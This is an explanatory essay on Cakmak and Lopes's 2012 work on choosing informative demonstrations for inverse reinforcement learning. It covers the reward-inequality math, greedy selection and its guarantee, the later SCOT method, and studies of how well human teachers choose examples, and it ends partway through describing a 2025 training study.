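# Cakmak and Lopes on Teaching Machines an Objective by Well-Chosen Demonstrations

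## What problem did Cakmak and Lopes set out to solve?

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a machine learns an objective by watching someone pursue it. The machine assumes that the behaviour it observes serves some objective well and works out which objective would explain that behaviour. How much it can learn depends on what its teacher chooses to show. Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, asked which demonstrations a teacher should choose to convey the objective with as few as possible.

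Cakmak and Lopes begin with a small map of roads. A teacher wants a machine to travel to a target, T, and to prefer green areas on the way. The teacher can start the demonstration at A, B or C. Starting at A and taking the green road shows the preference. Starting at B reveals nothing, and starting at C reveals only a preference between a longer and a shorter road. In all three demonstrations, the teacher behaves exactly as the machine should. But a path is informative only because of the alternatives the teacher passed over, and those alternatives reveal the preference for green only when the teacher starts at A.

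In 2012 Maya Cakmak was finishing a doctorate in robotics at Georgia Tech, and Manuel Lopes was a researcher in Bordeaux at INRIA, the French national institute for computer science. Cakmak had been studying how ordinary people teach robots. Her thesis, *Guided Teaching Interactions with Robots* (2012), gives the example of someone teaching a household robot to fold laundry. The owner may waste time demonstrating long and short trousers separately when the robot represents them identically, or may assume that a lesson on T-shirts covers sweaters when the robot cannot apply it to them. To address these problems, Cakmak tried having robots ask questions and giving teachers written instructions.

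Lopes had already worked on the problem from the learner's side. In *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009) built a learner that asks its demonstrator what to do in particular states. It keeps a probability distribution over possible reward functions and asks about the states where those functions differ most on the right action. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) are still developing the idea in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In their 2012 paper, Cakmak and Lopes return the choice of examples to the teacher.

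### What a good teacher is worth

Algorithmic teaching is the study of the smallest set of examples from which a given learner can identify a target. In the standard illustration, a learner has to locate a threshold on a line from labelled points. Points to the left of the threshold are negative and points to the right are positive. A sensible learner guesses a threshold between the rightmost negative example and the leftmost positive one.

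Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, compare how many examples a learner needs to locate the boundary between two labels on a line from 0 to 1, with a tolerated error of 0.001. If the examples arrive at random, the learner needs on the order of 1,000, because n random points lie about 1/n apart. An active learner, which selects the points to be labeled, needs around 10, because it can pick the middle of the remaining interval each time and halve it. A teacher who already knows the boundary needs only two examples, one just on either side of it. With a tolerated error of a millionth, the random learner needs about a million examples and the active learner about 20, while the teacher still needs two.

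So a good teacher can beat even a learner that asks perfect questions. Cakmak and Thomaz (2014), in *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, use the same illustration to argue for improving the teacher where machine learning has usually tried to improve the learner. (Andrea Thomaz was Cakmak's doctoral adviser.)

The usual measure of how hard something is to teach comes from Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*. They take a concept to be a rule that sorts instances into positive and negative, and a concept class C to be the set of rules that the learner considers possible. A teaching sequence for a concept c is a list of labelled examples with which c, and no other member of C, is consistent. Write T(c) for the set of all such sequences and |τ| for the length of a sequence τ. The teaching dimension is then

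TD(C) = max over c in C of ( min over τ in T(c) of |τ| ).

In words, take the shortest teaching sequence for each concept, and report the length for the concept that needs the most. On a line with finitely many points the threshold class has teaching dimension two, because a negative point and a positive point next to each other leave room for only one boundary. (On a continuous line two examples can only squeeze the boundary into a gap as narrow as the teacher likes.)

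The definition requires the sequence to work for any learner that stays consistent with the examples. Goldman and Kearns added this requirement to rule out collusion, since the teacher and learner could otherwise agree on a code in which the choice of example identifies the answer.

Rules that require several features at once also take few examples to teach. Suppose objects have six yes-or-no features and membership depends on two of them. The teacher shows a positive example, then another positive example with the four irrelevant features reversed, which proves that those four don't matter. Two negative examples, each with one relevant feature reversed, then show that both of those features are required.

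Teaching can require many examples. Suppose a class contains one rule that accepts all of 100 instances and 100 other rules that each reject a different instance. To teach "accept everything", the teacher must show all 100 instances, since each example eliminates only one rival. Finding the shortest teaching sequence can also be hard. Goldman and Kearns proved the task equivalent to minimum set cover, the problem of covering a collection of items with as few sets as possible, which has no known efficient general method.

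A teacher who knows the answer may still need examples to convey it. Zhu and colleagues mention a geologist who can sort rocks but cannot put the boundary between rock types directly into a student's head. They also point out that someone may know precisely what they want and still be unable to write it in the parameters that a learning program uses. Anyone who has tried to specify a robot's goals as a list of numbers is familiar with this second difficulty.

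All of this work concerned classification. Cakmak and Lopes say that no algorithm existed for optimally teaching a sequential decision task, in which one action determines what choices come next. They thought such an algorithm could let an automatic tutor train people in flying or surgery with less practice. It could also show human teachers what an informative demonstration looks like, since Cakmak and Lopes found in their own study that human teachers rarely teach optimally without help.

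### How a choice constrains the reward

The formal setting is a Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential choice. It has states, such as the squares of a map, and actions, such as moves between squares. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state. A policy π assigns an action to each state, and the reward function R assigns a number to each state.

Rewards that arrive later count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies the reward once for every step of delay, so with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. The value of starting in state s₀ and following the policy is the expected discounted total:

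V(s₀) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ].

A learner could simply copy the teacher's actions. An IRL learner instead tries to recover the reward behind them, which, as Lopes and colleagues had argued in 2009, lets it cope with differences between its own abilities and the demonstrator's. Cakmak and Lopes assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features:

R(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + … = w·f(s).

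Each feature f describes something about the state, such as whether the ground there is dark, and its weight w measures how much that matters. The learner can see the features but has to infer the weights.

Because the reward is a sum, the weights can be pulled out of the expression for value. What remains is the vector of feature counts, the expected discounted amount of each feature that the policy will meet:

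μ(s₀) = E[ f(s₀) + γf(s₁) + γ²f(s₂) + … ], and so V(s₀) = w·μ(s₀).

The feature counts describe what a route contains, and the weights say what its contents are worth.

Now suppose the teacher is in state s and takes action a. Let μ(s,a) be the feature counts that result from taking a first and following the teacher's policy afterwards, and let μ(s,b) be the same for some alternative b. The value of taking a is w·μ(s,a), and the value of taking b is w·μ(s,b). If the teacher is maximising reward, a must be at least as good as every available alternative:

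w·μ(s,a) ≥ w·μ(s,b) for every b.

Moving everything to one side gives the inequality on which the paper rests:

w·(μ(s,a) − μ(s,b)) ≥ 0 for every b.

Suppose two routes lead to the same goal, one across six light squares and the other across two dark squares, with no discounting. The teacher takes the long light route. The goal appears in both sets of feature counts and cancels, which leaves the inequality 6w(light) − 2w(dark) ≥ 0. If a light square has weight −1, a dark square must have weight −3 or lower. The learner now knows that the penalty for a dark square is at least three times the penalty for a light one, and it can discard every set of weights that violates the inequality, but it has learned nothing about the value of the goal.

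Each such inequality restricts the possible weights to a half-space whose boundary passes through the origin. The true weights lie in the intersection of these half-spaces. A demonstration is a path of states and actions, so it can contribute many inequalities.

The same inequality explains why the starting point matters on the road map. At B, all the available actions lead to the same feature counts, so the difference is zero, every set of weights satisfies the inequality, and the demonstration rules out no weights. At C, the routes differ in length, so a demonstration rules out weights based on the value they assign to length. The teacher has to start at A to separate weights that assign a positive value to green from weights that assign it none.

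Even perfect teaching leaves some ambiguity. Doubling all the weights changes none of the teacher's choices, and a reward of zero everywhere satisfies every inequality. Lopes and colleagues had already called the IRL problem ill-posed because many reward functions can make the same policy optimal. The 2012 formulation also treats every demonstrated action as optimal, so a single mistake by the teacher could permanently eliminate the true weights. By contrast, the 2009 learner assumed that the demonstrator was more likely to choose better actions but could sometimes choose a worse one.

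### Two maps and four tasks

Cakmak and Lopes tested their ideas on two grid maps with obstacles, which they kept simple so people could understand the tasks. Every open square has exactly one of three features. On the first map, one corner holds a star, where the journey ends, and the other open squares are light or dark grey. On the second map, one corner holds a star and another a diamond, either of which ends the journey, and the other open squares are all light grey.

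Each map is used for two tasks, each defined by a set of weights that Cakmak lists in her thesis. Cakmak and Lopes explained the weights to human participants through a story about a robot on a foreign planet, in which battery energy represented the penalty for crossing the ground and treasure represented the value of the goals.

| Task | Features, in order | Weights | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|---|
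| 1 | star, light grey, dark grey | [2, −1, −1] | Take the shortest path to the star; both kinds of ground use the same energy. |
| 2 | star, light grey, dark grey | [2, −1, −10] | Reach the star but avoid dark ground, which uses ten times the energy, even at the price of a detour. |
| 3 | star, diamond, light grey | [1, 1, −1] | Go to whichever goal is nearer; they hold equal treasure. |
| 4 | star, diamond, light grey | [1, 2, −1] | Favour the diamond, which holds twice the treasure, even from some squares that lie closer to the star. |

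Tasks 1 and 2 share a map, so the learner cannot tell them apart from the terrain. Most possible lessons may not help much either. For example, a robot that starts beside the star makes the same move under both sets of weights. To separate the two tasks, the teacher needs a starting square from which the robot must choose between a short dark route and a longer light one. The second map has a similar problem because a robot that starts right next to the diamond will go there whether the diamond is worth one or two.

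## How does the algorithm choose demonstrations, and how good is its choice?

Cakmak and Lopes's algorithm receives the true weights as input. From these it can compute the teacher's optimal policy, every path the teacher might show, and the inequalities each path would give the learner. It then chooses among the paths by counting how many candidate weights each would eliminate.

### Counting the weights that survive

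The algorithm draws N sets of weights at random from a box in which each weight lies between −M and M. It pools the demonstrations chosen so far into a collection D and checks every sampled set of weights against all the inequalities that D implies. The score of D is

G(D) = −(number of samples that satisfy every inequality) / N.

Before the first demonstration every sample survives, so G is −1. If no sample survives, G is 0. The uncertainty is G without its minus sign, so raising G lowers the uncertainty. The boundary of every inequality passes through the origin, so a larger box enlarges the surviving region in proportion and doesn't change G.

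Finding the best set of demonstrations outright would mean comparing every combination of paths. The algorithm adds one path at a time instead:

1. For each possible starting square, work out the average G that would result from adding one of the teacher's optimal paths from that square. Choose the square with the highest average.
2. Generate several optimal paths from that square and choose the one that raises G most. (If the teacher has only one optimal path from each square, there is nothing to choose here.)
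3. Add the path to D if it raises G, and start again unless G has reached a threshold ε.

Since G is never above zero, ε has to be negative, such as −0.01. With a positive ε, the loop as printed in the paper would never end.

As a made-up example, suppose the only unknown weights are w(light) and w(dark), both between −1 and 1, and there is no discounting. The teacher first chooses six light squares over two dark ones, as in the earlier example, so w(dark) ≤ 3w(light). The boundary of this constraint passes through the centre of the box of possible weights, so the choice rules out half of the box.

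Next, the teacher crosses two dark squares instead of eight light ones, so w(dark) ≥ 4w(light). Both inequalities can hold only if light ground carries a penalty and the penalty for dark ground is between three and four times as large. The remaining weights form a thin triangle with one corner at the origin. Where w(dark) = −1, w(light) runs from −1/3 to −1/4, so the triangle has a base of 1/12, a height of 1 and an area of 1/24. The whole box has an area of 4, so the uncertainty is 1/96, or about 0.010.

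Suppose the second demonstration had instead shown the teacher crossing two dark squares to avoid 20 light ones. The learner would infer only that w(dark) ≥ 10w(light), and the uncertainty would be 7/240, or about 0.029, which is nearly three times as large. Almost anyone would make that choice, so the learner gains little information from it. Choosing between two dark squares and eight light ones is a closer decision, and fewer weights are consistent with the teacher's choice to cross the dark ones.

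But a close choice has this advantage only when combined with other demonstrations. Alone, each of the three choices in the example eliminates exactly half the box, as does any single inequality whose boundary passes through the origin. So the algorithm has to score each path together with the ones it has already chosen.

### What greedy choice guarantees

An algorithm that takes the best-looking path at each step could miss a pair of paths that work better together. Cakmak and Lopes offer a theorem to limit the damage. If D_g is the set that the algorithm chooses and D_OPT is the best set, then

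G(D_g) ≥ (1 − 1/e) · G(D_OPT),

where e is about 2.718 and the factor 1 − 1/e is about 0.63.

The theorem's inequality can't be right as printed, because G is negative. Suppose the best set leaves 1% of the weights, so that G(D_OPT) = −0.01. By the theorem, G(D_g) is then at least −0.0063, so the greedy set leaves at most 0.63% of the weights, which is less than the best set leaves. The inequality can hold only when the best set leaves nothing. In her thesis, Cakmak adds the condition that the theorem applies "for a given number of demonstrations", but she keeps the negative G.

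The repair is simple, though neither the paper nor the thesis makes it. The general theorem behind the result, as Krause and Golovin (2014), in *Submodular Function Maximization*, state it, requires a score that is never negative. The share of the box that the demonstrations eliminate, 1 + G(D), meets that condition. For two sets with the same number of demonstrations, the correct statement is

1 + G(D_g) ≥ (1 − 1/e) · (1 + G(D_OPT)).

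The proof depends on diminishing returns, which mathematicians call submodularity. A demonstration can eliminate only weights that earlier ones have not, so it never eliminates more when it comes later. In the example above, the choice between two dark squares and 20 light ones eliminates about 47% of the box if it comes second, but nothing if it comes after both of the other choices, because they already imply it.

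Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher (1978), in *An analysis of approximations for maximizing submodular set functions—I*, used this property to bound how far greedy choice can fall short of the best choice. Suppose the best k demonstrations would eliminate some share of the box, and the greedy set so far falls short of that share by some gap. Adding all k of the best demonstrations now would close the gap. By diminishing returns, at least one of them alone would close at least 1/k of it, and the greedy choice does at least as well as that one. So each step leaves at most 1 − 1/k of the previous gap. After k steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of its original size, which never exceeds 1/e, or about 0.37.

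Even the corrected guarantee is weak. If the best set eliminates 99% of the weights, the greedy set is guaranteed to eliminate only about 63%, so it could leave about 37%. That is only modestly better than a single informative inequality, which eliminates half.

The guarantee is stronger for very short lessons. With one demonstration, the fraction (1 − 1/k)^k is zero, so the greedy choice is the best choice. With two, it is a quarter, so the greedy pair eliminates at least 75% of what the best pair would. This assumes that each step finds the best available path. The algorithm may miss that path when the teacher has several optimal paths from one square, because it chooses a starting square by the average over its paths before comparing the paths individually. Cakmak and Lopes acknowledge the problem and argue that a small error in the search does little harm.

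The guarantee also improves if the greedy algorithm may choose more demonstrations than the set it is compared with. Krause and Golovin note that choosing five times as many raises the factor from 0.63 to 0.99. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar result for a learner that chooses the environments in which it watches someone act. They score a set of observations by the volume of reward functions it rules out, the same positive quantity that repairs the 2012 theorem. Their greedy method needs at most n·ln(V/ε) observations, where V is the total volume, to come within ε of what the best n observations can guarantee. If V is 1 and ε is 0.01, that is about 4.6 times n.

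### What the algorithm chose

These are all worst cases, and the four navigation tasks were far easier. The algorithm stopped after one demonstration on Tasks 1 and 2 and after two on Tasks 3 and 4.

In Task 1, where both kinds of ground carry the same penalty, the chosen path starts at the farthest square from which the two routes to the star are equally long. In Task 2, where the penalty for dark ground is ten times as large, the start moves to a square from which the long light route and the dark one have roughly equal total penalties. The teacher takes the light route, so the learner can infer that dark ground carries a very large penalty. The starting square from Task 1 would teach less here, since equal penalties would also explain the path taken from there.

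Task 3 has two equally valuable goals, and the best starting squares lie around the midpoint between them. One path isn't enough, because a learner that sees the robot go to the star might conclude that the robot is avoiding the diamond. In Task 4 the diamond is worth twice as much as the star, which moves the point where the choice between them is close. Cakmak and Lopes write that this point moves towards the more valuable goal, but the weights imply that it moves towards the star, because a robot halfway between the goals would go to the diamond.

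Cakmak and Lopes compared the algorithm's demonstrations with ones from random starting squares. The teacher followed the optimal policy in both cases, so only the choice of start differed. They measured the remaining uncertainty, trained an IRL learner on each set, and counted how often its actions matched the true policy. On average, reaching similar performance took about 16 times as many random demonstrations in Tasks 1 and 2, and about eight times as many in Tasks 3 and 4. Tasks 2 and 4, whose weights are less balanced, were harder to learn.

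These ratios are rough. The algorithm used one demonstration on the first two tasks and two on the others, so both ratios correspond to about 16 random demonstrations. That is also the last value marked on the axis of the learning curves in Cakmak's thesis. The thesis plots correct actions on a scale from 80% to 100%, which suggests that learners with random demonstrations already acted correctly in most squares. Choosing the start well mattered for the remaining squares. The test also used just two small maps with three features each, where random sampling can easily estimate a volume.

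### Where volume misleads

Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, examined what happens beyond such small maps. They objected first to the stopping threshold, which limits how many weights remain possible. A teacher cares about how badly the learner might behave, and the relation between the two varies from task to task. The algorithm never stops if the threshold is set too low, and it stops before the learner knows what to do if the threshold is too high.

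In the 2012 results, the demonstrations the algorithm chose left an uncertainty of 0.16 on Task 1 and 0.0006 on Task 2. An uncertainty limit of 0.1 would rule out the one chosen for Task 1. A limit of 0.2 would allow it, but would also allow demonstrations for Task 2 that leave far more uncertainty than the chosen one.

Volume is also hard to estimate when there are many features. Calculating it exactly belongs to a class of counting problems with no known efficient method, and random sampling becomes unreliable as the number of dimensions grows. If the surviving region fills one ten-millionth of the box, a sample of a million points will probably miss it. The estimate is then zero, and no further demonstration can lower it, even if the learner still has much to learn.

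The third problem arises even with two features. Suppose the teacher considers six light squares and two dark squares equally good and demonstrates both routes. The demonstrations imply w(dark) ≤ 3w(light) and w(dark) ≥ 3w(light), so w(dark) must equal 3w(light). The remaining weights form a line, which has no area, so the algorithm scores this as complete certainty. But the line contains both (−0.2, −0.6) and (0.2, 0.6), so the demonstrations don't even establish whether crossing ground is penalized or rewarded.

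Choosing demonstrations greedily makes this error more likely. Once a path has passed through a square with two equally good actions, the highest-scoring next path is one that returns to that square and takes the other action. Brown and Niekum give an example on a small grid where the 2012 method's uncertainty estimate falls to zero, even though the demonstrations contain no evidence about the relative value of red and grey squares. A teacher who always takes the same action in each square would avoid this error, but the difficulty with high dimensions would remain.

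### Covering inequalities instead

Brown and Niekum's remedy begins with a different target. The behavioural equivalence class of a policy is the set of all weights under which that policy is optimal:

BEC(π) = { w : π is optimal for the reward w·f(s) }.

The class consists of the weights that satisfy the half-space inequality for every state, every optimal action in that state and every alternative. A learner with any weights in this class can follow the teacher's policy without loss, unless those weights give every state the same reward. Once the remaining weights all lie in the class, the teacher has no reason to narrow them further, whether they fill a sixth of the box or a thousandth.

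Cakmak and Lopes use the example of a grid of six squares, one grey and the rest white, with a discount factor of 0.9. The journey ends in the upper left corner, and the best route from the upper right corner goes around the grey square. Only two of the inequalities that this policy implies matter: a white square can't have a positive weight, and the penalty for the grey square must be at least 2.539 times the penalty for a white one (3 times without discounting). The learner can infer both from a path that starts in the upper right corner. From a less informative path, which they also show, the learner can tell that neither colour has a positive weight and that grey is no better than white, but not that grey is any worse.

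Their algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), works directly with such inequalities. It lists all the inequalities that define the class and uses linear programming to remove any that the others imply. In the earlier example with light and dark ground, this step would remove the inequality from the choice between two dark squares and 20 light ones. SCOT then generates candidate paths and repeatedly picks the one that covers the most remaining inequalities. It stops when none are left, so it needs no samples and no threshold.

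Brown and Niekum compared the methods on 20 random nine-by-nine grid worlds with eight features. Each demonstration was a single state-action pair, meaning one square and the move the teacher makes there. They ran the 2012 method until no new pair reduced its estimate of the uncertainty, so they didn't have to tune a threshold. For comparison, they also drew pairs at random from the optimal policy.

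| Method | State-action pairs chosen | Wrong actions | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 method, 10,000 samples | 3.85 | 44.1% | 248 |
| 2012 method, 100,000 samples | 5.15 | 31.4% | 568 |
| 2012 method, 1 million samples | 6.65 | 19.6% | 1,621 |
| 2012 method, 10 million samples | 8.45 | 18.6% | 10,291 |
| Random pairs | 17.70 | 10.1% | 0.00 |
| SCOT | 17.16 | 0.67% | 0.97 |

With ten million samples, the 2012 method ran for almost three hours and stopped after choosing about half as many pairs as SCOT. The learner acted wrongly in nearly a fifth of the squares. Random pairs led to fewer errors, but there were twice as many of them. Comparing SCOT with the random pairs is a fairer test of teaching, since the numbers of pairs are almost equal. Choosing pairs with SCOT instead of at random cut the errors from 10.1% to 0.67%. Removing redundant inequalities also kept the number of pairs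 down. Without that step, SCOT chose 66.74 pairs and the errors hardly changed.

Both of the 2012 method's main weaknesses applied in this test, because there were eight features and the teacher could show several equally good actions. Brown and Niekum therefore ran another test in which the teacher always took the same action in each square and paths were up to six steps long. The 2012 method still chose too few demonstrations when there were ten or more features, even with a million samples.

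Brown and Niekum's guarantee for SCOT also needs correcting. They apply the factor 1 − 1/e to the minimum number of demonstrations that define the class, but that factor describes how much a greedy method can cover with a fixed number of choices, and SCOT continues until it has covered every inequality. The standard guarantee for that problem is that greedy choice uses at most 1 + ln m times the minimum number of demonstrations, where m is the number of inequalities to cover. With 20 inequalities, SCOT might use up to four times as many demonstrations as necessary. This affects only the length of the lesson, because SCOT still covers every inequality. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extends SCOT to several environments and still uses volume to describe how much ambiguity remains.

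A near-optimal teacher also provides a benchmark for learners that ask their own questions. On 100 random grid worlds, Brown and Niekum compared SCOT's demonstrations with those that several of these learners requested. The strategy that Lopes, Melo and Montesano proposed in 2009 did no better in the end than asking at random. A newer strategy, which asks about the state where the learner's current choice could plausibly lose the most reward, performed almost as well as SCOT.

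## How do people compare with the optimal teacher?

A person can't check thousands of candidate weights before choosing a path, as the algorithm can, and has to guess which path will be informative. To find out how well people guess, Cakmak and Lopes recruited 80 people, aged 22 to 56, through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each person taught one of the four navigation tasks, and half first read some advice on teaching, which made eight groups of ten. Everyone earned $0.25, with a $4 prize for the person who trained the best learner with the fewest examples.

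The participants knew the objective the robot was meant to learn, and they could hardly demonstrate it badly, because an applet drew the optimal path from any square they clicked. They then pressed a button to send that path to the robot. They chose only where to start and, on Tasks 3 and 4, how many paths to show, while Tasks 1 and 2 allowed just one. This setup isolates the decision that the algorithm makes, but it leaves out most of what goes wrong when people teach real robots.

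The unguided groups read only that they should try to choose the most informative paths. The guided groups read a short paragraph of "teaching guidance", with advice to let the robot see every type of terrain and to show which way to go where several routes are reasonable. According to the guidance, a path is more informative if the alternatives near its start are also good, and less informative if they are obviously bad. Cakmak and Lopes wrote the guidance after looking at the algorithm's choices, and they used the same wording for all four tasks.

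| Task | Optimal teachers, unguided | Optimal teachers, guided | Mean uncertainty, unguided | Mean uncertainty, guided | Uncertainty, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.0006 |
| 3 | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.035 |
| 4 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.027 |

In total, 5 of the 40 unguided people taught optimally, compared with 17 of the 40 guided ones. The five were not just lucky. When asked about their strategy, one person described trying to include "as many crossroads as possible", which is close to the advice the guided groups received.

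The gap between people and the algorithm is widest on Task 2, where dark ground uses ten times as much energy. A single informative inequality rules out half of the candidate weights, and the average unguided demonstration ruled out slightly fewer. With guidance, the average fraction of weights left was 0.30, which probably combines two very different outcomes. Four people chose the algorithm's path, which leaves almost none. If the other six each left about half, the mean would be 0.30 and the standard deviation about 0.25, as Cakmak and Lopes report. They point out that three of the six came close, with paths through the junction where the robot must choose between the long light road and the short dark one, but this seems to have improved their results very little on the paper's measure.

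Cakmak and Lopes also list the common mistakes. On Tasks 2 and 4, some people assumed that the longest path would teach the most, but a long path may consist mainly of moves the robot would make under almost any weights. On Tasks 1 and 2, some started very close to the goal, where there is little to decide. On Task 4, others tried to involve obstacles, although the robot must go around a wall whatever the weights are. On Tasks 3 and 4, some showed too few paths.

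### How much the guidance helped

Cakmak and Lopes write that the guidance had a statistically significant effect only on Task 3, but their table gives a p-value below 0.05 for Task 2, 0.07 for Task 3 and 0.06 for Task 4. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the guidance had no effect. The test statistic for Task 2 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02, so the table is probably right and the sentence wrong. Even the Task 2 result is uncertain, because running four tests makes it more likely that at least one will appear significant by chance. The usual correction for this would require a p-value below 0.0125.

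The row for Task 1 also contains an error. If four of the ten guided people matched the algorithm's uncertainty of 0.16 and the group's mean was 0.31, the standard deviation must be at least 0.12, but the table gives 0.04. This doesn't affect the main result, since the guidance made no clear difference on Task 1.

The four tasks together give much better evidence than any one of them. The guided group did better on all four. If guidance had no effect, a split as uneven as 5 of 40 against 17 of 40 would arise in only about 1 in 200 studies (by Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts).

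But Cakmak asked only the guided participants whether they had understood the instructions, then deleted the data of those who said they had not and recruited replacements. People who understand written instructions may also be better at choosing paths, so this screening could have favoured the guided group.

The number of replacements is unknown, but a later study allows a rough estimate. When Cakmak and Thomaz gave similar guidance to 160 people in 2014, 17 reported trouble understanding it. At that rate, Cakmak and Lopes would have replaced about five people. Even if none of the five would have taught optimally, including them would make the comparison 17 of 45 against 5 of 40, with a p-value of about 0.01. So the replacements probably don't explain the whole effect, though they do mean the results describe people who understood the advice.

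A larger problem is that Cakmak and Lopes report no test of a real IRL learner trained on the demonstrations that people chose, though they ran one for the algorithm's demonstrations and for random ones. They scored people by uncertainty, the quantity the algorithm minimises, and based the guidance on the algorithm's choices. The study therefore shows that people can learn to choose more as the algorithm does. It doesn't show how much better a robot would then behave, because the uncertainty measure, the volume of surviving weights, is an unreliable guide to behaviour.

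### Teaching categories

In *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners* (2010), Cakmak and Thomaz had already found the same pattern in a simpler setting. They asked 24 people to teach a humanoid robot, Simon, to recognise a "house", a pink triangle on top of a square. Each arrangement of two paper shapes had six features, three of which mattered. The optimal strategy is to show two very different houses and then three near misses, five examples in all. Only six of the 24 people ever ruled out every wrong rule, and those six needed about 11 examples on average. Only two people changed all the irrelevant features at once.

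A second experiment, with 20 people and a simulated robot, tested whether people fell short of the optimal teacher because they weren't trying to be efficient. Everyone first taught one concept without advice. Ten people were then asked to teach another with as few examples and questions as possible, while the other ten were given the optimal strategy in three steps. Asking for efficiency hardly changed the kinds of examples people gave, and Cakmak and Thomaz suspect that it mainly made them stop too soon. A bigger prize therefore probably wouldn't have fixed the unguided groups' teaching in 2012.

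Explaining the strategy worked better, but only partly. Seven of the ten people managed the first half, which was to vary every irrelevant feature. Most then had trouble with the near misses. After changing one important feature, they gave that same feature another new value instead of moving on to the next feature. Only one person taught the concept in five examples. Still, the estimated time until the robot classified everything correctly fell from 86 seconds without advice to 56 with it.

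The 2014 study repeated this on a larger scale, with four experiments and 280 people. In the first, participants taught a simulated robot to recognise a type of cartoon face, and half had step-by-step instructions. At the point where an optimal teacher would have finished, the learner's accuracy was 82% with instructions and 39% without. Of the 80 people with instructions, 17 taught optimally, compared with one of the 80 without. Yet 57 of those with instructions said they had no problem following them, so many must have made mistakes without noticing.

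The second experiment replaced the steps with a looser rule of thumb, which was to make the positive examples as varied as possible and choose negative examples that are almost positive. This also improved teaching, but less than the steps did. People complained that they didn't know how many examples to give or when to stop. The 2012 guidance has the same weakness. It describes a good path, but offers no procedure for finding one and doesn't specify how many to show.

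In the last two experiments, a similar rule helped people teach a program to recognise polar bears in photographs and a Greek letter drawn with a mouse. The learner's accuracy rose faster with guidance in both cases. The advantage lasted with the letter but disappeared by the end with the polar bears, because both groups had taught the program almost perfectly. These experiments usefully supplement the 2012 study because Cakmak and Thomaz measured what the trained learners could do and kept the participants who found the guidance hard to understand.

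Many people in these experiments began with typical or obvious examples, which teach such learners little. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest that these people were treating the machine as a human pupil. Changing one feature at a time helps a person, who may struggle to notice everything that differs between two examples, but it is inefficient for a program that can track all the features at once.

A mathematical argument also supports starting with easy examples. *How Do Humans Teach* (2011), by Khan, Zhu and Mutlu, had people teach a robot which objects it could grasp with one hand. According to the survey *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020), some participants started with simple cases and gradually made them harder, and Khan, Zhu and Mutlu propose that this minimizes the learner's expected error at each step. Cakmak and Thomaz add that most people in that study started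 at the two extremes and that nobody started at the boundary.

The argument depends on the learner not knowing which property matters. Two borderline objects differ only slightly in size and may differ more in colour or weight, so the learner could easily pick the wrong property. The difference in size is hard to miss when one object is very small and the other very large. A learner that already knows it is looking for a threshold on size doesn't need this help. Cakmak and Thomaz accept this point. They call people's teaching suboptimal only for the learners they tested, and say that the same examples may be optimal for another learner.

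### Choosing every step

People seem to teach fairly well in a different kind of experiment. In *Showing versus doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) had people move through a grid of coloured tiles to a goal. Each of the three tile colours was either safe or dangerous, and stepping on a dangerous tile lost two points. The participants knew which colours were dangerous. Half of them only had to complete the task and collect points. The others also knew that a partner would watch their route and use what it revealed on a new grid, and that the partner's points would count towards their own bonus.

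The 29 people who were only doing the task took efficient routes. The 29 who were also showing it took detours through several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when plain white ones were available, and looped back and forth between safe tiles. They returned to a tile 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the others. Ho and colleagues trained a standard IRL algorithm on both sets of routes, and it recovered the true rewards more accurately from the routes of the people who were showing the task.

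Human observers benefited too. In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) showed the same routes to new participants and asked which colours were safe. The odds of a correct answer were about 1.5 times as high for routes from the showing group. Telling observers that the demonstrator was trying to communicate raised the odds by a further factor of only 1.14, so most of the benefit came from the routes themselves.

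This is compatible with the 2012 results, partly because the two studies use different baselines. Ho and colleagues compared people who were teaching with people who were not. Cakmak and Lopes compared human teachers with an algorithm, and even their unguided participants knew that they should choose informative paths. Someone can teach far better than a person who isn't trying to teach and still fall far short of the algorithm. Since Cakmak and Lopes had no group that simply performed the task, we can't tell from their study how much better unguided teaching was than just performing the task.

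The participants also had different tools. Ho's participants could choose every step, and they lost no points for detours over white tiles or safe coloured tiles. The two groups won about the same number of points. On the 2012 maps every step used energy, and the applet drew only optimal paths, so nobody could exaggerate or double back. Doing so would also have misled the 2012 learner, which treats every action as optimal and would have inferred that the detour was the best route.

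What people had to convey also differed. A teacher can show that a colour is safe just by stepping on it, but to show that dark ground carries ten times the penalty of light ground, the teacher has to find the square from which the two routes have almost equal total penalties. That requires a calculation, and since people were paid 25 cents, it's not surprising that few did it in their heads.

### Practice with feedback

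Practice may help people teach better even when a paragraph of advice does not. In *Training People to Reward Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025) tested this with 20 novices, ten of whom received feedback derived from machine teaching. The participants taught a robot arm to move to a point. On each trial, they saw the arm's position and a proposed movement, and set a slider to show how much reward the movement deserved. Those receiving feedback then saw the ideal reward on a second bar.

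The training had five stages. Participants first learned that positions equally far from the target should get equal rewards for movements of the same size towards it, and then that the direction of a movement did not affect its reward. The next two covered distance from the target and the size of the movement, and the last mixed everything at random. Afterwards, participants taught the practised skill again without feedback, along with a second skill, reaching a line, which they had tried once before the training but never practised.

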